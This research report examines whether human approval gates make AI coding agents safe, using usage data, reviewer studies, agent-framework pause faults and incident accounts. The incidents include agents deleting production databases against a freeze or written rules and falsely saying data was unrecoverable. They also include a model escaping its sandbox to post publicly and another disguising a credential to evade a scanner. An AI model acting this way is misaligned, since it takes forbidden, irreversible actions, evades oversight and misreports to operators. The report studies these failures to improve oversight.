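Anthropic first reported that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. Most prompts are for harmless commands, which an attentive person would also approve, so these rates don't show that users weren't reading them.

With $p$, $d$ and $f$ as the error, detection and false-hold rates from the earlier cost calculation, now for the actions a person reviews, the approval rate is

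$$
A = 1 - pd - (1-p)f.
$$

Suppose 3% of the actions are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects exactly those and approves 97%. A reviewer who rejects 3% of actions at random also approves 97% but catches only 3% of the errors. We can't tell the two reviewers apart without knowing which actions were wrong.

Other usage data make inattention more likely but don't prove it. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. However, users may reject a plan because of taste or a change of mind, and a single command gives them less to dislike. By June 2026, 62% of users had switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Many people evidently don't think the prompts are worth answering, and they may be right about commands they run 50 times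 a day.

An earlier Anthropic study, summarised in jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, found that the use of automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to more than 40% among those with at least 750 sessions. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this as a shift from checking each step to stepping in when something looks unusual. The study's own text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that Claude Code asks about every action by default, so some of the change may just be users adjusting the settings to suit themselves. People who dislike supervising an agent may also give up before their 750th session, which would leave more trusting users in the experienced group.

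### What people catch and what they miss

To measure directly how often reviewers catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

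The testers weren't working on their own projects, so an approved command couldn't have hurt them. Developers protecting their own files would probably catch more. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of such commands, and people outside the study could catch three times as many and still miss more than half.

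The results also show that a second check adds little when the reviewer isn't paying attention. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch.

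People did better in a study with fewer prompts and plainer descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. They also refused about 6% of the actions the task required. This is one of the few measurements of false holds by people.

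Not every approval in Yan's study was a mistake. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, a call nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Twelve approved permanently deleting the timesheet, which is harder to defend. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had far more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one dangerous command in a long session.

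*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 36 programmers could find errors that, unlike those in the two studies above, were not visible in the prompt. Each programmer completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). When they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

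In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the defect by leaving a balance that wasn't zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not have. Participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 cases. They missed the defect in five of those cases, recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other means.

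Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a company that picks its most enthusiastic agent users as reviewers may not be picking the best reviewers.

Deliberate deception is harder still to notice. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of attacks carried out through AI agents, 75.9% of users said they check the agent's work, but users noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in a medical task, the one they rated as riskiest. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), by contrast, people were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs when supervising an agent in 14 of 16 tasks. This was partly because they stopped the task whenever the agent did something unexpected, which would also stop a good deal of correct work. They also tended to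 watch the agent's path and overlook the rest of the page.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for independent evidence. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, someone follows the machine's advice although other evidence contradicts it. For example, a reviewer might approve the deletion of `db-7f3a` because the agent calls it unused, even though the inventory on the same screen lists it as production. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. A reviewer might not read a call, for instance, because an automatic check has passed it.

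In a randomised study that Stein describes, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy on written cases by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points compared with no advice. Expertise reduces the effect of bad advice but doesn't remove it. In a simulator, pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, even though they had said they wouldn't.

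Approval fatigue is a loss of attention caused by answering too many prompts. It builds up over time, whereas automation bias can affect even the first decision. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That fits fatigue, but the post doesn't say whether the researchers chose the timing of those commands at random. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

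Reliability can have a similar effect even when reviewers aren't tired. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. If the pattern is real, a single success undoes much of the caution a failure creates. People would then supervise more accurate agents less well, because those agents' failures are further apart.

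### Whether approval by a person is enough

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, argue that putting a person in the loop doesn't by itself make an agent safe. They studied how agents perform ordinary research tasks in a computational biology laboratory. In their account, people can intervene usefully only if they know what the system can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing, and have real control over it.

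Passi and Singh also object that if a company makes an employee approve every action but gives them no time or expertise to check, the employee takes the blame for failures they could not have prevented. They use an existing term for such a person, "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash. They want the builders of agents and the organisations that deploy them to share the responsibility. Builders would make it easier to trace a result back to the steps that produced it, and deployers would give reviewers training, authority and access to records after an incident.

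Passi and Singh want to keep people involved, and most of those who defend human approval want it for only some actions. Wei You Pan, a technology officer at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that banks should reserve human judgement for cases such as suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new recipient. Pan adds that a checkpoint may be worth keeping for audit or accountability even if the reviewer seldom intervenes. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, despite the poor performance of its testers.

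Neither side recommends asking a person for constant approval. They disagree mainly about whether a person would decide well if given fewer decisions, presented more clearly. Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows in detail why supervision is difficult, but it doesn't measure how often a well-supported reviewer fails.

### Tests of fewer holds, better screens and accountability

Yan's study directly tested reducing the number of prompts. One group was asked to approve every action. For a second group, a model let 8 of the 18 actions through and sent the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went too far. A third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

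| | Approved every action | Model screened first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Excessive actions blocked in total | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on decisions, including rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Neither way of reducing the number of prompts made people stricter. Participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they then approved more of the excessive actions than either of the other groups. Yan can't say why, but writing the rules may have made participants feel protected, and they saw prompts only for the kinds of action their rules didn't already block or allow. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but excluding them gave a similar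 result.

The study is a weak test of whether fewer prompts reduce fatigue, since 18 decisions in about ten minutes won't tire many people. It does show that a rule protects users only if it settles the decision without asking them. A "never" rule would have blocked every attempt to read private data without stopping any required action, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

A better screen can make review faster. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 participants found an agent's errors more quickly with a redesigned record of its steps. The improvement was moderate to large (a standardised difference of 0.65), but the group was small, and faster detection doesn't show that people found more errors. Adding the machine's reasons may not help. In the medical study that Stein describes, clinicians who received biased advice with an explanation did 9.1 points worse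 than without advice, which was not significantly different from the result for those who received biased advice without an explanation. This is another reason to show the gate's own evidence first. Too much detail also defeats the purpose of delegating. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) felt that following an agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

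Reviewing research like Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 2000 experiment on accountability and automation bias, Stein reports that people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of omission and commission. Being required only to follow a procedure didn't protect them in the same way. Teams did no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag, perhaps because of social loafing. These findings favour giving a gate one named reviewer who is accountable for the accuracy of the decision, rather than a group queue or a required click.

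These experiments predate AI agents, and their participants could find the contradicting evidence if they looked. Making reviewers accountable for a decision they cannot check would produce the crumple zone that Passi and Singh describe. It might also lead them to refuse anything doubtful, so a test on agents should count false holds as well as misses.

Feedback is another possible remedy. Halfway through their study, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their first three solutions had failed. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were more likely to reveal the defect, and they more often understood what they saw. Practice may explain part of the gain, because every participant received feedback. A company could similarly plant harmless test cases among real approval requests and tell reviewers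 which ones they missed. The results would also measure $d$, which can't be determined from an approval rate.

### What human review costs

Pan supports the case for fewer checks by citing a figure from the consultancy McKinsey that human oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of an agent's variable running costs. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) gives that figure only for customer service in banking, where model usage makes up another 20 to 25%. It bases the figure on McKinsey's own analysis and doesn't explain the method or say how many banks the analysis covers.

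The figure is also a share of costs, so it can be high simply because the other costs are low. If review costs $75 and model usage $25, halving the price of the model raises the share for review from 75% to 86%, even though spending on review stays the same. The figure leaves out fixed costs such as computing infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent. It also doesn't describe a system in which a person approves everything. In a related example, where an agent opens accounts for new bank customers, McKinsey expects experts to review only 10 to 20% of the agent's runs. It estimates that the full cost of opening an account, including that review, would still fall from $50–$150 to $10–$30.

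## Whether the hold works in deployed software: framework tests and incident reports

A gate can prevent an error only if a held action stays held. Developers often get the hold from an agent framework, a software library that runs the agent's loop and has a built-in pause for approval. In *Stop Means Stop*, independent researcher Sajjad Khan tested whether the pause and stop functions in six frameworks do what an operator would expect.

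Khan sets four requirements, shown in the table below. In all four, an action "runs" when it is committed, for example when a mail system accepts an email for delivery. The frameworks don't formally promise to meet these requirements. Khan infers them from function names, advice to developers and documentation. According to LangGraph's documentation, for instance, developers can "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input".

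The tests used no language model. For each framework, Khan wrote small programs with plain functions in place of real tools, and each function logged an entry when its action would have taken effect. The results are therefore easy to repeat, but they can't show how often real agents run into the faults. The frameworks were LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no pause to test.

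| Requirement | Frameworks that failed |
|---|---|
| Nothing that needs approval runs between the pause and the decision | 5 of 5 |
| A rejected action never runs | 5 of 5 |
| Each action runs at most once | 2 of 5 |
| Nothing takes effect after the operator sees that the run has stopped | 6 of 6, in at least one setup |

### What ran during the pause

Suppose an agent decides, in a single step, to delete `db-7f3a` and to email customers that their old records are gone. The framework pauses for approval of the deletion. In all five frameworks, this kind of pause stopped only its own branch of the work, and an action on a neighbouring branch went ahead. The operator can still reject the deletion, but the customers already have the email. Khan acknowledges that the first two rows of the table describe this same fault in two ways.

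Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval gate. All 577 actions on other branches in the same step as the gate ran before the approval decision. None of the 363 actions after the gate ran before the decision, nor did any of the 331 actions that LangGraph had scheduled for later steps on other branches. A developer can therefore protect a deletion by putting the gate directly before it, but the pause does not necessarily hold everything else the agent is doing.

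Khan connected four live models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that had tended to trigger the fault. In 215 of 1,200 runs, a consequential action ran during the pause. But the test program put the approval request and the consequential action on separate branches. A developer would more naturally put the request before the action that needs it, and then only the harmless lookups beside it would have run during the pause. The 215 runs therefore show that real models can trigger the fault when the request and the action are on separate branches, but not how often an action runs before its own approval.

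On ordinary customer-service tasks from τ-Bench, the models mostly made one change at a time. None of the 71 batches of calls in which GPT-4o or Claude included a write also included a read. GPT-4o put two or more writes together in 9 of its 52 batches, and Claude never did. When a task clearly called for two actions, such as deploying software and announcing it, GPT-4o issued both at once in all 500 runs. The risk therefore depends heavily on the task, and a company has more reason to check its framework if its agents often have to take an action and tell the customer about it.

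### Repeated and late actions

The two frameworks that ran actions twice were the two versions of LangGraph. After an approval, LangGraph reruns the paused step from the beginning. If that step charges a customer's card and then asks for approval to ship the goods, approving the shipment causes a second charge. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour, so a careful developer can avoid the second charge by putting the charge after the approval or in a separate step. The other three frameworks keep a record of completed work and don't repeat it.

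Every framework failed the last requirement because they usually send running code a request to stop, and some code can't respond until it has finished. In the five Python frameworks, a tool running on its own thread (a separate line of execution) could complete its action after the operator had seen the run cancelled. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, this happened without a separate thread.

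*enclawed* (2026), a design for securing personal AI assistants, stops an agent only at set points between actions, because killing the code mid-action can leave data half changed. If the operator stops the agent while it is waiting for an approval, the request lapses. This is reasonable, but operators need to know that pressing "stop" may not stop an action already under way.

Timeout behavior varied more. The OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't let developers set its timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt, so they learn about the problem before the agent runs. CrewAI reports the timeout only after the late action has taken effect.

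### An external repair and its cost

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that must release each action before it happens. The agent's tool sends SoundGate the run's identity and a key that identifies the action, such as the refund for a particular order. If an action needs approval, SoundGate holds it until an authenticated decision arrives. It refuses any action that it has already released, that someone has rejected, or that comes from a cancelled run. The framework's branches still run in parallel, but none can complete a write without a release.

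With this in place, SoundGate blocked every fault that Khan had found in the six frameworks, and no consequential action ran during the pause in the same 1,200 live runs. To check for false holds, Khan ran 20 τ-Bench tasks with automatic approval, and SoundGate released all 20 writes. The test was small, and because approval was automatic, it couldn't have revealed a bad decision by a reviewer.

The delay was small, about 1.1 milliseconds per write in tasks that typically lasted about 37 seconds. A version that saves every decision to disk before replying typically took 7 to 11 milliseconds, which is still negligible when a person needs a minute to answer. The connecting code is 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript. As Khan points out, the bigger job is finding every tool in a company's software that can change something and routing it through the gate.

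If even one tool is not routed through the gate, its actions go unchecked. Khan therefore also tested operating-system rules that block the agent's tools from reaching any network address except the gate's. A tool that was left out then fails with an error, which somebody will notice. These rules work on Linux, but shared files and local connections between programs need additional rules.

The gate itself can also be faulty. Randomised testing showed that an early version of SoundGate could release the same held action twice. Khan fixed this, and later checks of a mathematical model of the gate found a second error, in how it recorded late rejections. Few companies will test an approval feature this thoroughly, but they can at least reject a harmless action in a trial run and check that it is not carried out.

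### Replit: a freeze that existed only in writing

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, but the agent deleted his live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data, so the agent evidently had access to both the development and production environments.

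SFist (2025) reports that, in Lemkin's screenshots, the agent wrote that it had ignored an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". That instruction describes a hold point, but it was only written text, so stopping depended on the agent following it.

This is the easiest of the incidents for a gate to catch. The gate would only have to check for a freeze and refuse every write to the production database until Lemkin lifted the freeze, without interpreting the agent's intent. Replit also chose a more basic remedy. According to Fortune (2025), it began automatically separating development from production databases, improved its system for restoring earlier versions, and developed a planning mode in which the agent can't change live code.

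The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he then restored it. Someone who trusted the agent's claim might have given up, so after an incident an operator should check the system's state directly.

### PocketOS: a route around the safeguards

An agent deleted the PocketOS database on 24 April 2026 despite several safeguards. Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the access token the agent found was meant for adding and removing web domains but could also delete storage volumes. Both the project and Cursor, the coding tool in which the agent ran, had written rules against destructive commands. The agent called the programming interface of Railway, the hosting provider, directly, which bypassed the 48-hour delay on deletions made through Railway's website.

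Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, questions PocketOS's decision to store the token among its own files. If the token had covered only the staging environment, it probably couldn't have deleted a production volume, and no hold would have been necessary.

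With a hold, Crane would probably have seen that something was wrong. The request contained little more than the command to delete a volume and an identifier beginning `3d2c42fb`, which is no more informative than `db-7f3a`. But nobody had asked for a deletion, so he would have had a reason to refuse it even without knowing what the volume contained. A gate that looked up the volume could also have shown him what was in it.

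The gate would also have had to cover all shell commands or operate at Railway's end. The agent sent its request with a general-purpose command for contacting web services, so a gate attached to a dedicated Railway tool would not have received the call. Crane asks for a confirmation at Railway's end that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests a text message, an email or typing the volume's name. Typing the name is the weakest of these, since an agent that can send the deletion request can probably look up the name.

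### OpenAI: a post that nobody could take back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a better training method. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions and opened a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone can read on GitHub.

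The model had no authority to publish anything. OpenAI had also put it in a sandbox that should have blocked outside access, but the model found a weakness after an hour of trying and got out. Earlier models had given up at this point.

A reviewer who saw the request to post publicly alongside the instruction to use only Slack would have had enough evidence to refuse. It is less certain that the request would have reached a reviewer, because a hold on the agent's normal publishing tool works only if the sandbox blocks other ways to post. The agent's hour of attempts to get past the restrictions was an earlier warning, and pausing the run then would have prevented the post.

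OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The harm seems slight in this case, but people who saw a leaked password or a customer's medical file would also still know what it said after the post was deleted. A gate should therefore treat publishing as irreversible even when the website has a delete button.

### OpenAI: a sequence of acceptable steps

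In one case from the same account, monitoring single actions would probably not have been enough. The model had been assigned a problem and noticed that other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to retrieve them from the evaluation system, but a scanner detected an access credential in its code and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the credential to evade the scanner.

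The authority here was access to the evaluation system, which the model evidently had some way to reach, and the existing check was the scanner. OpenAI says each step in such a case can look acceptable on its own. A gate that checked only the later code might have released it, because the code no longer contained anything obviously forbidden. A gate with a record of the earlier refusal would have been much more likely to stop it.

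The model also said, in both its comments to the user and its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. This complicates the case for hiding an agent's commentary from its reviewer, as Anthropic does in Claude Code, because such a reviewer would have missed the admission. A developer could instead let one monitor read the commentary and use it only to stop an action, never to release one.

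OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows each session as a whole. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue after a false alarm. The company also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and the company judged all the misses to be low severity. OpenAI gives no numbers. The model also doesn't always attempt the same action again in a replay, so some of the apparent improvement could be chance.

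One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to end every process that the model had permission to end on a shared computing system. It did no damage because it timed out before it ran. OpenAI doesn't explain how it graded severity, but if it counted this miss as minor because of the timeout, the grade reflects luck as well as the safeguards. A company reviewing its own near misses should ask what each action would have done if it had worked.

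### What incident reports can't establish

None of these accounts includes the number of similar tasks that agents completed without trouble, so they can't establish an accident rate. They are also a selected group, since Lemkin and Crane had audiences and reasons to complain in public, and OpenAI chose which of its failures to describe. Less noticeable errors, such as an agent changing the wrong customer's address, may never be reported.

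Khan faced the same problem when looking for cases in which users had encountered the framework faults. Khan searched public issue trackers and found 13 direct reports, six about repeated actions, five about parallel approvals and two about cancellation. None described an action that ran while somebody was deciding whether to allow it. Such cases may be rare, or operators may not realise that the action happened before their decision. Khan rightly does not calculate a rate from the 13 reports.

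The records can be wrong about the damage too. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports "significant data loss", which matched Crane's account at the time but does not reflect the later recovery. The OECD labels the summaries in both entries as AI-generated. Adding up losses from such records would overstate the total.

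Accidents that a gate prevents are even harder to count, because they rarely produce a report. Counting refused actions in a log doesn't give the number either, because some of those actions were correct, some would have failed anyway, and some would have done damage that the operator could easily reverse. An agent may also reach the same result by another route after a refusal, as OpenAI's model tried to do.

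A gate looks more reliable in hindsight than it would have been, because we now know that the PocketOS deletion should have been refused. A reviewer at the time would have seen an unfamiliar identifier, perhaps after approving dozens of harmless commands. In similar conditions, Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw.

The right rule is also easy to choose after an accident. Stopping all four incidents would have required rules for database writes, volume deletions, public posts and the use of credentials. Agents do all of these things legitimately, and the incident reports don't show how often the same rules would have interrupted correct work. A fairer test would set the rules in advance, run the gate on complete logs from both ordinary and failed sessions, and count missed errors and false holds. OpenAI's replay covered only situations in which the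 model had already misbehaved, so it could reveal misses but gives little evidence of how often the monitor would interrupt a session with nothing wrong.
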